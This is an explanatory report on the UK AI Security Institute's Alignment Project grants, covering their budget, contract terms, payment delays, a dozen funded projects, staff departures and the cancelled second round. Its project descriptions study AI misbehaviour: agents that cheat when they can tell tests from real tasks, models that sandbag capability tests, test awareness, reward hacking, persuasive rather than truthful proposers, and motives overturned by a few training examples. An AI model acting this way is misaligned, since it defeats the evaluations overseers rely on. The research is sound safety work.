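| Overheads, at 20% of the two salary items | £16,000 |
| Cloud computing | £20,000 |
| Travel | £4,000 |
| **Total** | **£120,000** |

Overheads are general costs such as rent, heating and the finance department. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let organisations claim no overheads, claim a flat 20% of labour costs, or submit their own calculation. The flat rate was faster because AISI didn't have to check it. A university with overheads above 20% of labour costs would have had to choose between speed and recovering its full costs.

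Grants could also cover small equipment and software licences. They couldn't pay for staff training, since AISI expected teams to have the necessary skills already, or for equipment meant mainly for use after the project. Maya also couldn't set aside money for unexpected costs. If her experiments needed twice as much computing as she had planned, she could ask for more, but AISI didn't promise to provide it.

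Teams abroad also bore an exchange-rate risk, because they had to convert their costs into pounds at the rate on the day they applied, and AISI would pay in pounds. If the pound then fell 5% against a team's own currency, a £450,000 grant would be worth £22,500 less, measured at the original rate.

### Who made the final decision

Maya's sponsor could read her full application before she submitted it but took no part in judging it. AISI introduced this rule to prevent "advocacy bias". Someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to succeed and may find its weaknesses harder to see.

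Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals in depth, and a moderation board then considered them. Such boards usually compare reviewers' scores across all proposals, so that one unusually harsh reviewer doesn't cause a good project to be rejected. Funders could also score proposals by their own criteria. AISI had said in its advance guidance that a "Selection Board Panel" would make the final decisions. The panel may be the same group as the moderation board, but AISI hasn't published the members of either.

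Keeping sponsors out of the final decision was a sensible precaution, and an improvement on the Challenge Fund, for which AISI had described no such separation. But AISI promised only that the panel would be independent of the sponsors, which didn't rule out the sponsors' close colleagues. The sponsors had also chosen the shortlist, the stage at which most applicants were rejected. If they shared a blind spot, the final reviewers never saw the proposals that would have revealed it. AISI could have reduced this risk by asking outsiders to read a random sample of the rejected applications.

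### The three-month gap before the announcement

AISI planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November 2025, at most ten weeks after the deadline. The British government announced the awards on 19 February 2026, three months after the last planned date, and neither it nor AISI has explained the gap.

Some of it was probably only a delay in publicity. The UK government announced the awards as part of the AI Impact Summit in India, where ministers could present them alongside the new money from OpenAI and Microsoft. At least one winner already knew, since the ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, Germany, had announced its grant on 10 February.

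The job advert suggests that AISI had made many of the decisions even earlier. The advert is undated, but AISI listed the project's launch among its achievements of the past six months, which would date the advert to about the end of January at the latest. AISI also wrote that it had distributed "tens of millions of pounds". It can't have paid out that much so soon, but it had presumably promised the money to particular teams.

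The decisions still seem to have been late. When Irving appealed for more funders on 27 November, six weeks after full applications were due, he still had about 100 promising proposals, almost exactly the number shortlisted. Either AISI hadn't finished the final review, or it liked nearly every proposal and couldn't afford them all.

The search for more funding is therefore the most likely cause of the delay. With £15 million, AISI could have accepted the proposals it liked best in November, but it had good reason to keep the other applicants waiting while it looked for new funders. Arranging agreements for teams in eight countries may have added to the delay.

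### What the average award hides

AISI and its partners haven't published the amount of each grant, so the average award of £450,000 doesn't show how they divided the money. The average would be the same if every team had received £450,000, or if 20 had received £1 million each and the other 40 had received £175,000 each. In the second case, a typical project would have been closer in size to a Challenge Fund grant than to the average.

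The projects also lasted for different lengths of time. A grant of £450,000 can pay for a large team for six months or a small one for two years. ELLIS said its award would pay five researchers to work full time for two years. King's College London offered a postdoc on a similar project £45,000 to £52,500 a year. If ELLIS pays similar salaries, its ten person-years of work would cost £450,000 to £525,000 in salaries alone, which would make its grant larger than average.

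If the £27 million included Amazon's £5 million in computing credits, the average cash grant would have been about £367,000. Some of the total may also not have gone to these projects. In February the government described it as money available for research, but the AI Security Institute now says it was awarded to "over 60" projects.

### The grant agreement

Maya's university had two weeks to sign the funding agreement after receiving it. Applicants could not normally negotiate DSIT's standard agreement. A reader of the project's website pointed out in *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals* that the link to it was missing, so applicants may not have been able to read it at first. The published version showed signs of haste, including cross-references to a nonexistent "paragraph 0" and an official's question about whether to change a clause.

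Only grants of a type called minimal financial assistance count towards the £315,000 limit in British subsidy law. The limit applies only to an "enterprise", meaning any organisation that offers goods or services in a market. Whether an organisation qualifies depends on its activity, so a research body that sold AI models might count as an enterprise, while a university doing basic research generally wouldn't.

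DSIT's agreement also requires the funded work to be research without a commercial purpose, so a start-up couldn't use the money to develop a product for sale. This helps explain why AISI wanted venture capital investors in the coalition.

**Ownership of the results.** Maya's university would own her detector and anything else the project produced. In return, it would give DSIT a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the results in support of other projects. DSIT could pass the software on to another grantee, publish it or sell it. The university could also sell it, because the licence isn't exclusive. Unlike the Systemic Safety Grants, the agreement doesn't require an open-source licence. Some teams chose openness anyway, including ELLIS, which plans to release its results as open source.

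Researchers with a DSIT grant don't need the department's approval to publish their findings, and they can spend some of the grant on publishing them. They have to acknowledge the funding and keep DSIT's confidential information secret. They can't spend the money on lobbying, but they can use it to give evidence to Parliament or advise the government.

DSIT can stop paying, and demand its money back, if an employee "brings the Authority into disrepute", which could still make a cautious university nervous. Nothing suggests that DSIT would use this clause against an unwelcome finding, such as a flaw in a safety method that the government had endorsed, but an exemption for honest research results would have removed the doubt.

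DSIT can change the work or the size of the grant with reasonable notice, but the university can't change the work on its own. Either side can end the agreement for any reason with 30 working days' notice (about six weeks), which DSIT shortened from the three months in its underlying terms. DSIT won't pay the cost of ending anyone's employment. If it cancelled Maya's grant in the fourth month, her university would have to find other money for the postdoc or pay to end the postdoc's contract.

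**Reports.** Maya would send DSIT a progress report every month and typically have a monthly call with her sponsor. She would then submit a final report on her findings, which AISI would check against the agreed outcomes. If she couldn't finish the project, the funder might ask for part of the money back unless she had a good reason. An independent auditor would have to confirm that the university had spent the grant properly, and the university would have to keep its records for seven years. A non-profit with four researchers and no finance department might have to pay someone to do this work, which a university already has staff to do.

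### Waiting for the first payment

After signing the agreement, the university could receive money only if the Treasury approved the grant or DSIT waived this condition. The university also had to pay each month's costs before claiming them back.

Suppose Maya's project started on 1 June 2026. The university would have until 14 July, the tenth working day of the month, to claim what it spent in June. The agreement sets no deadline for DSIT to approve the claim, but DSIT must pay within 30 days of approving it. If approval took a week, the money could arrive as late as 20 August. By then the university would have spent about £26,000 of the £120,000 and received nothing.

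Payment in arrears favours organisations that already have money. A university can easily wait for £26,000, but a small non-profit with an average grant of £450,000 over one year would have to cover almost £100,000 from its own funds during the same delay. Many small non-profits would have to ask a donor for a bridging loan, and the agreement requires DSIT's written consent for borrowing connected with the grant.

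AISI could make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances. Small groups would have benefited more if AISI had offered this to any non-profit whose savings covered less than three months of the project's costs. The public could have lost some money if a group failed to deliver, but AISI could have limited the risk by advancing only the first two months' costs.

### Short deadlines and university hiring

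In an early version of its guidance, AISI scheduled the first project meeting within two weeks of signing. It later changed this to "ideally" within two weeks and told applicants they could ask for a later start.

King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate in Mechanism Design for AI Alignment* (2026) advertises a job on a project that AISI selected and EPSRC funded, almost certainly as part of the Alignment Project. King's published the advert on 24 February, five days after the awards became public, and gave applicants two weeks to apply, but allowed a start as late as 1 September. The contract ends on 29 February 2028, so a researcher who started then would have 18 months, instead of the two years possible with a start at the beginning of March.

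DSIT's agreement is less flexible than AISI's answers to applicants. If the work doesn't begin within three months of the agreed start date, DSIT can suspend or end the grant. Maya could avoid this by choosing a later start date. She could also begin the work herself while she recruited, but a lecturer with a full teaching timetable can't do much of a postdoc's job, and the monthly milestones would still fall due.

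ELLIS received DSIT money for two years, longer than the 4 to 6 months AISI had recommended for its own grants. The longer term gives the team time to make up for a slow start.

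## What the sixty funded projects study

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it described three of the projects and linked to a full list of winners. It said the projects covered mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but the announcement gave no totals by field, country or type of organisation.

The table below lists 12 projects that their teams, hosts or funders have described publicly. It includes the King's College London project, which is almost certainly one of the 60.

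| Team | Host | Country | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio's non-profit | LawZero | Canada | Scientist AI |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Yale, MIT | US | Rules and incentives for AI agents |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Stanford | US | Making the results of training predictable |
| Benjamin Van Roy | Stanford | US | A mathematical model of misalignment |
| John Duchi, Van Roy, Ramesh Johari | Stanford | US | Data on honest human preferences |
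| Zhijing Jin | University of Toronto | Canada | Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents |
| Yonatan Kahn | University of Toronto | Canada | Particle physics data for studying how AI learns |
| Linglong Kong | University of Alberta | Canada | Correcting a model by further training |
| Bei Jiang | University of Alberta | Canada | Measuring very rare failures |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany | Models that notice when they are being tested |
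| Not named in the job advert | King's College London | UK | Mechanism design for alignment |
| Sid Baines, Jonathan Bostock and colleagues | Arcadia Impact | UK | Teaching a model its motives through documents |

Five of these projects are in Canada, four in the United States, two in Britain and one in Germany. Universities lead nine, and none belongs to a company. These shares probably don't hold for all 60 projects, because Canada's funder announced every project it paid for, while most other backers announced none.

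Three of the 12 use economics or game theory, three use statistics and two use physics. The physics projects are slightly surprising because physics had no section of its own in the research agenda. Cryptography and cognitive science each had one, but none of the 12 is mainly about either field. AISI did say that cognitive science was represented among the winners. Complexity theory is missing from the table, but the Alignment Project supported a paper on it.

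At least three papers that acknowledge the project's funding had appeared by September 2026. Most of the other teams have so far published only their plans.

### Scientist AI: tracking sources and checking hypotheses

LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, which it hopes will be safe by design rather than through rules added later. The grant covers two parts of the design.

The first deals with the reliability of information. A language model learns by predicting text, which doesn't separate facts from opinions. If many websites claim that a supplement cures migraines, the model learns to write that it does. LawZero's "contextualization" system tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is. The model might then learn that the manufacturer's advert claims a cure and that a trial of 400 patients found no effect. Both records can be accurate, so the model still has to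 work out whether the supplement works.

This could also affect how the model behaves. The web contains plenty of threats, flattery and lies, which a model trained to imitate it can pick up. LawZero hopes a model that treats such text as a record of what somebody wrote will be less likely to copy it.

Much depends on how well the system can rate its sources. The Oxford, McGill and Mila team that AISI funded under the Systemic Safety Grants tried to predict experts' ratings of websites, and even its best model made some very large errors. A wrong rating could do harm if it led Scientist AI to trust a bad source more than it otherwise would.

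The second part pairs a proposer with a checker. Suppose the pumps at a waterworks keep failing.

1. The proposer suggests that voltage spikes are damaging the motors, and gives its reasons.
2. The checker looks for evidence, such as whether a spike came before each failure.
3. The two exchange messages in ordinary language, so an engineer can read why the system accepted or rejected the idea.

LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it shouldn't try to bring about any outcome. This gives it less reason to deceive anyone. A checker that was trying to get the waterworks to buy new motors, for example, would have a reason to approve the voltage theory regardless of the evidence.

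The proposer still poses a risk. If training rewards it for getting hypotheses past the checker, it could learn to be persuasive instead of right. Readable messages help only if they contain the reasoning that produced the answer, and AISI's own agenda describes hidden messages in ordinary text as an unsolved problem. AISI called the project essential groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems, a strong claim for two design ideas that have no published tests under the grant yet.

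### Rules that give an AI a reason to be honest

Bergemann and Morris are economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour. In mechanism design, a designer chooses the rules of a game whose players know things the designer doesn't. An auctioneer, for example, can choose rules that give bidders a reason to reveal what a painting is worth to them. In information design, the rules stay the same and the designer chooses what the players know.

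A simple case shows how information design might apply to AI. Suppose an AI agent gains 10 points by cheating on a real task but loses 30 if it cheats during a test. If it can tell tests from real tasks, it cheats on every real task. If it can't, and half of its tasks are tests, cheating earns it 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 points on average, so it doesn't cheat. The same holds as long as more than a quarter of the tasks are tests.

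An agent that remembers thousands of earlier tasks may learn to recognise the tests. AISI said the team would study "memory design", which uses developers' ability to make an AI forget, something an employer can't do to a person.

The team's first results are in mechanism design. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops a theory of AI agents whose aims and abilities are both unknown. Its main assumption is that an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one. For example, a model that can write working code may fail a coding test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a model that can't write working code has no way to pass.

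An example with invented numbers illustrates their formulas. A company lets an AI agent buy advertising. The right amount to spend on a campaign is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100,000. The agent learns the right amount but the company doesn't, and the agent is always biased towards spending a fixed sum more than that. The company can only set a spending limit, and it wants to keep the average squared error low, so one large mistake counts for more than several small ones.

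For an agent that overspends by £10,000, the best limit is £90,000. This limit affects spending only when the right amount is above £80,000, and in those cases the right amount averages £90,000. In general, the best limit is £100,000 minus the overspend.

Now suppose the company has one of two models, with equal probability.

- The weak model can't run a campaign of more than £80,000, and overspends by £10,000.
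- The strong model can spend any amount, and overspends by £50,000.

If the company knew whether its model was weak or strong, it would let a weak model spend up to £80,000, the most it can handle, and limit a strong one to £50,000. It doesn't know, so it tests the model. But a strong model can deliberately fail the test and get the £80,000 limit.

| Situation | Limit for the weak model | Limit for the strong model | Typical error |
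|---|---|---|---|
| The company knows which model it has | £80,000 | £50,000 | £21,600 |
| The strong model fails the test on purpose | £80,000 | £80,000 | £25,400 |
| The company ignores the test and sets one limit | £64,000 | £64,000 | £23,800 |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error across both models.)

No set of spending limits serves the company better than the single limit, so the test is useless. The test would work perfectly if the strong model were the better behaved of the two. With the two overspends swapped, the company would want to give the weak model £50,000 and the strong one £90,000. The strong model would then gain nothing by failing the test, and the weak one couldn't pass it.

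Bergemann and colleagues proved this for any number of ability levels. The result matters because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that tie an AI system's release to its results on capability tests. In the economists' model, the value of such a policy depends on whether more capable systems are better or worse aligned, which nobody knows.

A second result concerns interpretability, which the paper defines as how narrow the range of possible biases is after training. A designer who can set limits will accept a less predictable AI in exchange for a smaller average bias, because the limit restrains the worst cases. In one example, the average overspend is equivalent to £31,000. Once the standard deviation passes about £22,000, more uncertainty makes the human slightly better off, because the limit restrains AIs that would overspend heavily, while those with a weaker tendency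 to overspend spend more sensibly.

This odd result comes largely from the definition. In practice, interpretability researchers try to find out how biased a particular model is. A company that learned this could set the limit to suit that model, so the knowledge wouldn't leave it worse off.

They also showed that a weak AI monitor can, in theory, choose rewards that lead a stronger AI to do exactly what people want, even if the monitor has an unknown bias of its own. This works only if the monitor can see the stronger AI's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning.

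Bergemann and colleagues argue that the approach works even if AI systems have no preferences, because economists can describe any system that makes consistent choices as if it were maximising something, just as an auctioneer can predict bids without understanding the bidders' brains. They expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more consistent. They describe their examples as deliberately simplified and hope that experiments will follow. A single number for how far an AI overspends leaves out most of what people fear from misaligned systems, which might pursue an aim that nobody thought to include in the economic model.

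Economists developed the theory of limited delegation in the 1970s and the theory of partly checkable claims in the 1980s. The new work applies both to AI agents. None of the paper's five examples deals with memory.

Jin's project in Toronto also uses game theory, but to study groups of AI agents that work together without supervision. Brooks says it aims to provide provable guarantees against misaligned behaviour and to develop tools that policymakers and developers could use to keep control of these groups.

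### Failures that ordinary tests miss

The cheating agent behaved well only because it couldn't recognise a test, but real models often can. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading models distinguished test transcripts from real ones far better than chance.

The team at the ELLIS Institute is studying this ability, which it calls test awareness. It plans to build benchmarks to measure it and probes to detect it in a model's internal activity. The team will also publish code for steering and recipes for "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault so they can study it.

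Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. A researcher might find a pattern that appears whenever a model suspects it is being tested, suppress that pattern and run the test again. If the model had refused to help with a cyber-attack and now agrees, it had refused partly because it suspected a test. If nothing changes, the researcher can be somewhat more confident in the result, though the model may have noticed the test in a way the probe didn't detect.

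Publishing all this will let other testers use it, but future models may train on the benchmarks and learn what tests look like.

Other failures go unseen because they are rare. If a tester runs *n* conversations without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in 100 million conversations would therefore take about 300 million conversations without a failure. Bei Jiang wants to use statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events. AI researchers seldom use these tools, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where she is a fellow.

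The announcements don't specify which tools she has in mind, but a common one, called splitting, shows how they can save work. Suppose a model gives out dangerous instructions only after a conversation has passed through four stages, and one conversation in 100 gets from each stage to the next. A tester runs 10,000 conversations, keeps the hundred or so that reach the first stage, and starts 10,000 new continuations from those. After four rounds the tester has run 40,000 conversations and can estimate a probability of

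(1/100)⁴ = 1 in 100 million.

Splitting depends on knowing the stages. A model that behaved perfectly until it saw one particular password would show no warning signs before that, so splitting would do no better than ordinary testing.

### Energy Conserving Descent

Silverstein and Ganguli want to make the result of training easier to predict. A model's parameters are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. This can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is one setting of the parameters and its height is the loss.

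Gradient descent, the basis of most training methods, takes small steps downhill:

θ_new = θ − η∇*L*(θ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, *L* is the loss, ∇*L* points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and η sets the step size. The parameters move like a ball rolling through honey, which stops in whichever valley it reaches. Many methods add momentum, so the ball can roll over small bumps, but they also include friction, so it still comes to rest.

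Silverstein, a physicist, developed Energy Conserving Descent (ECD) with G. Bruno De Luca before the grant. It removes the friction, so the ball's total energy stays the same. In everyday mechanics, a ball without friction moves fastest at the bottom of a valley, which is the wrong place to hurry. The original version of ECD, from 2022, uses a different energy equation, similar to those in relativity:

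*E* = *L* / √(1 − *v*²/*L*)

*E* is the constant energy and *v* is the speed. Rearranging gives *v*² = *L*(1 − *L*²/*E*²). If *E* is 2, the ball moves at about 0.87 where the loss is 1, but only 0.1 where the loss is 0.01. The ball can't settle in a high valley, because stopping there would require losing energy. It slows down by itself as the loss approaches zero.

The equation also lets physicists calculate how much time the ball spends in each place, provided its motion is chaotic enough to explore the whole landscape. With *n* parameters and a loss *L* that is small compared with *E*, the probability of finding the ball at a given setting is roughly proportional to *L*^(−*n*/2). With ten parameters, a setting with half the loss is about 2⁵ = 32 times as likely.

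Developers might use this to steer training. Suppose two groups of solutions have the same low loss, but the misaligned group covers three times as much of the landscape, so training produces an aligned model 25% of the time. If the developers change the loss function so that the misaligned solutions have twice the loss, the odds against alignment fall from 3:1 to 3:32, and the chance of an aligned model rises to 91%. Nobody can do this calculation reliably with today's optimisers.

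The example assumes that developers can write a loss function that distinguishes the two groups, which is most of the alignment problem. Silverstein and Ganguli hope to steer training towards more complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. This may avoid the problem, because complexity may be easier to detect than bad intentions, but aligned solutions may not always be the more complex ones. The calculation also assumes that the ball has had time to explore thoroughly. A large model has billions of parameters, and its training may end long before it has explored that much.

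The team treats these as open questions. It plans to try ECD at a meaningful scale and see whether predictability gives any practical control. It will also test a change to attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. The project's title includes "symmetry breaking", so the change probably concerns the many ways to rotate an attention block's internal numbers without changing its output. Without friction, such a symmetry can keep the ball circling a good solution without settling into it.

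Kahn, in Toronto, borrows from physics in another way. Nobody knows the full process that produced the text on the internet, so it is hard to tell whether a language model has learned that process or only surface patterns in the text. Physicists can simulate particle collisions using hidden quantities they choose, so a researcher can check whether a model trained on the collisions has recovered those quantities, and how this changes with more data. The link to alignment is indirect, because a model that understands collisions correctly may still learn the wrong lesson from human feedback. According to Brooks, the case for the project is that current theory relies on data too simple to answer basic questions about how AI learns and generalises.

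### Whether documents can teach a model its motives

The clearest experimental result so far is largely negative. Developers can't show a model the right behaviour for every situation, so some try to teach it general principles first. Before teaching it particular tasks, they train it on many documents that describe how it should behave, a method called alignment midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these lessons survive. The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the work.

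The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses one of five ships for a trading voyage. They trained one group of models on documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-clause charter, another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control group on unrelated text. All three groups then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, so the examples did not reveal the dispatcher's motive. Finally, the researchers tested the models on voyages where the two motives conflicted.

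Midtraining worked well at first. With GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, the charter group followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit group chose profit 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter group then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit group chose profit only 46% of the time. The charter group's midtraining had used 190 million tokens, or word fragments. The conflicting examples contained between 45,000 and 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures).

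The effect of the 2% is a little less strange than it looks, because the other 98% of the examples were neutral, so every example relevant to the motive favoured the same side. But when the researchers used a mixture with 10% of examples favouring each side, both groups' original motives still weakened.

In another experiment, the task examples showed the models how to follow five of the charter's clauses and left two out. Midtraining on the full charter raised compliance with the missing clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced stories of dispatchers obeying those two clauses with general descriptions of the clauses, which suggests that midtraining works less well for good behaviour that researchers can describe but can't demonstrate.

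With a third model, the effect of midtraining also depended on the training method. It raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned the task by copying examples, but by only 8 points when it learned by trial and error without written reasoning. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose profit.

In conversation, the charter model that had seen the 2% looked almost the same as the one that hadn't. Both models' answers showed knowledge of the charter and put following rules above profit. A company that checked its model only by asking about the model's principles would have missed the difference.

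Baines and colleagues found that midtraining helped when the later training covered every rule and contained no mistakes. They acknowledge that AI companies, which keep their methods private, may do it better. Their instruction training used about a tenth as many tokens as a full public version and left out the stage in which models learn from human ratings. Longer training might make a motive more robust, but it would also create more chances for stray examples to get in.

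Kong's project in Alberta is about nearly the opposite question, whether developers can use a small amount of further training to correct a model that starts to cheat after its release. The dispatcher experiment suggests that a few examples can change behaviour quickly, and that a few more could change it back. Kong plans to use statistics to work out when people can trust such corrections and when they need stronger safeguards.

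### Where misalignment comes from

Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from his department at Stanford.

Van Roy's lecture notes from before the awards give some idea of where he might start. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter. An AI system trained on a badly specified reward can go wrong in the same way.

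A toy model shows why better training can make this worse. Suppose a system can adopt any of 1,000 behaviours. For 999 of them, the reward equals the real benefit and is never more than 10. The last exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn a reward of 12, but does 100 points of harm. A training process that picks the highest-scoring of ten random behaviours has a 1% chance of choosing the harmful one, and a process that tries all 1,000 will always choose it.

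A general theory would have to cover far more than this, including systems that learn aims nobody rewarded. It could show which features of training make a catastrophe possible, and so which ones to change. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over how likely a catastrophe is, and the theory couldn't show that without measurements of real systems.

Duchi, Van Roy and Johari are studying what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Developers usually collect comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers. If 70% choose answer A, everyone might find the two about equally good and lean slightly towards A, or 70% might mildly prefer A while the other 30% find it offensive. Even a million more of these comparisons wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Asking people how strongly they feel might, but it would also give anyone who wants to influence the system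 a reason to exaggerate, which is the kind of problem Bergemann and Morris study.

### Proofs in place of debates

*How to Avoid Debate*, a July 2026 paper that acknowledges the Alignment Project's support, is at the theoretical end of the agenda. It studies interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true.

In a standard example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. His friend says she can see that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she is always right. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be almost certain that the colours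 differ, even though he can't see the difference.

The paper's subtitle refers to "doubly efficient" proofs. In computer science, this normally means that the prover needs little more computing power than it takes to find the answer, and the verifier needs far less. Both properties matter for AI because developers won't use a method that makes a model thousands of times more expensive to run, and people need to check the model's work without redoing it.

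A method with a single prover would avoid one of debate's weaknesses. Debate needs a second AI system that is able and willing to expose the first one's mistakes, and two copies of the same model might share a blind spot or cooperate against the judge. In an interactive proof, the verifier instead tests the prover's claims by asking random questions. But such proofs normally apply to precisely defined computations, such as whether a program gives a certain output. Irving and his colleagues invented debate partly for questions that depend on human judgement, such as where to go on holiday. An interactive proof cannot check answers to those questions unless someone first turns the judgement into something a computer can evaluate.

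## Running the awards in 2026 and the planned second round

Besides money, AISI had offered the sixty winning teams a researcher to consult, computing credits and regular reviews of their progress. Less than four months after AISI announced the awards, several of its researchers behind the project launched their own non-profit. The second round, which AISI had planned for that summer, did not open.

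### Support after the award

The AI Security Institute describes the researcher as someone "with context in alignment to bounce ideas off throughout the project". This help is probably most useful to people from other fields, whom AISI particularly wanted to attract. One conversation could save months of work for an economist who has modelled AI agents but does not know which of the model's assumptions fail for real systems, or for a statistician who can estimate very rare failures but does not know which ones worry developers.

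A team's Research Sponsor normally advises it through the monthly calls. It is unclear whether the sponsor also decides if the team has met the milestones its payments depend on. If so, a struggling team would have a reason to hide its problems from the person best placed to help.

AISI wrote that its alignment team "can provide" support and that the project "can offer" credits, so neither is guaranteed.

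The money and the credits don't depend on who works at AISI, but the advice depends heavily on particular people.

### Who left AISI

Geoffrey Irving announced on 15 May 2026 that he would soon leave AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, a post on his website, he said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a non-profit for alignment research there. He called AISI his favourite job so far, offered to stay as an adviser and invited experienced researchers to apply for his role. He later told 80,000 Hours that living in the United States was better for his partner, and that London and the Bay Area were the two places where he could do his work.

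The non-profit, Sequent, launched on 10 June, according to the announcement date in Pfau's list of online posts. It later changed its name to Resolution. It brought together researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how AI models learn.

Resolution named three founders from AISI: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. It added that "more researchers" from the alignment team were joining but did not name them, and neither organisation has published a total. Since "researchers" is plural, at least five people from AISI were involved. The alignment team had 16 people, according to a job advert from around the start of the year. If all five belonged to it, the team lost nearly a third of its members, and it may have lost more.

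Irving's departure may have affected the grantees less than his title suggests. He wrote that by the end of his time at AISI only about a fifth of his technical advice concerned alignment, with the rest spread across most of the institute's research teams. The departure of the less senior people could matter more to a grantee if one of them was its sponsor.

### Who runs the work now

AISI still lists its alignment team as the source of support for grantees, but it doesn't appear to have announced who leads the team.

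AISI's vacancies in October 2026 give only a rough idea of its plans. The alignment category had one post, for someone to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents. AISI was also inviting interest from possible research directors for the whole institute. We can't tell from one vacancy how large the alignment team is, because it could have few openings whether it had replaced everyone who left or decided to stay small.

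AISI has a second alignment group, a sub-team of its red team that looks for misalignment in the most advanced models, according to the recruitment notice *Expression of Interest- Red Team*. Its members could presumably advise some grantees, such as the ELLIS researchers who study whether models notice when they are being tested. But their job is to test models, and AISI hasn't said that they have taken over any grants.

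The institute's leadership also changed that summer. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up AISI, was its new director. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. De Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as AISI's directors at the end of November.

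A smaller alignment team could probably still find time for monthly calls. Sixty projects shared among 16 people is about four each. Among 11 people it is five or six, which might add a few hours of work per person each month. Expertise is harder to replace. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI finds it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior researchers, and that the junior staff sometimes need more experienced advice themselves. A new sponsor could check whether a complexity theorist had delivered a promised report, but might not notice that the theorist was trying to prove the wrong theorem.

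No grantee seems to have said publicly whether its sponsor left or how the handover went. Irving's offer to keep advising AISI might have helped, though he didn't say whether he would also advise the grantees.

### What happened to the second round

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the awards on 19 February, it wrote that applications for the next round would open "this summer". It also wrote on the project's research priorities page that it expected applications to reopen in summer 2026. By August, however, it had posted on the project's website that it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026, but expected to run further academic grant programmes.

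AISI gave no reason in the notice. It published dozens of posts on its blog between the February announcement and 26 October, including ones on new partnerships with Microsoft and with Australia's institute, both of which back the Alignment Project. None was about the second round or the departures.

AISI may have dropped the round because the people who ran the first one had left, but the order of events can't establish that. In the same few months, the government announced that it would break up DSIT and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, and AISI changed its director. Any of these changes could have disrupted a large grant programme. AISI might also have wanted to see results from the first sixty projects before paying for more. There is no public evidence for any of these explanations, and Irving didn't mention the second round when he explained why he was leaving.

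A second round would also have needed new money, since the first had used all or nearly all of the £27 million. Neither AISI nor its partners announced a budget for the second round, even while they were still promising to hold it.

The notice doesn't rule out another round of the Alignment Project in 2027. But a future "academic" programme might be open only to universities, whereas the first round also funded non-profits such as LawZero and Arcadia Impact.

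### Resolution's $160 million

Resolution initially hoped to raise $100–150 million. It later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs.

The table below compares the grant with the Alignment Project. It converts dollars at about $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by the published figures for OpenAI's contribution.

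| | Alignment Project, first round | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Over £27 million ($36 million) | About £120 million ($160 million) |
| Guaranteed part | All of it | About £80 million ($108 million) |
| Funders | AISI and 15 partners | Coefficient Giving |
| Recipients | 60 teams in eight countries | One organisation, aiming for 40 to 80 staff within two years |
| Time to a decision | Over five months, from the deadline to the announcement | Six weeks, from the first conversation to confirmation |

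The whole grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, and the base alone is about three times its size. The base could have funded nearly 180 projects of the Alignment Project's average size, and is nine times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, by Transformer's estimate.

AISI took longer partly because it had to read more than 800 proposals, many of them from strangers, while Coefficient Giving had to judge one from a well-known group. But Coefficient Giving's six weeks was fast for a grant of this size, and a government department would struggle to match it.

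Much of the planned research is also on the Alignment Project's agenda. Resolution plans to work on learning theory, complexity theory and scalable oversight, including debate. It also wants to study "personas", the clusters of traits that models pick up from human writing. Its research directors will choose their own topics and staff and report to Irving.

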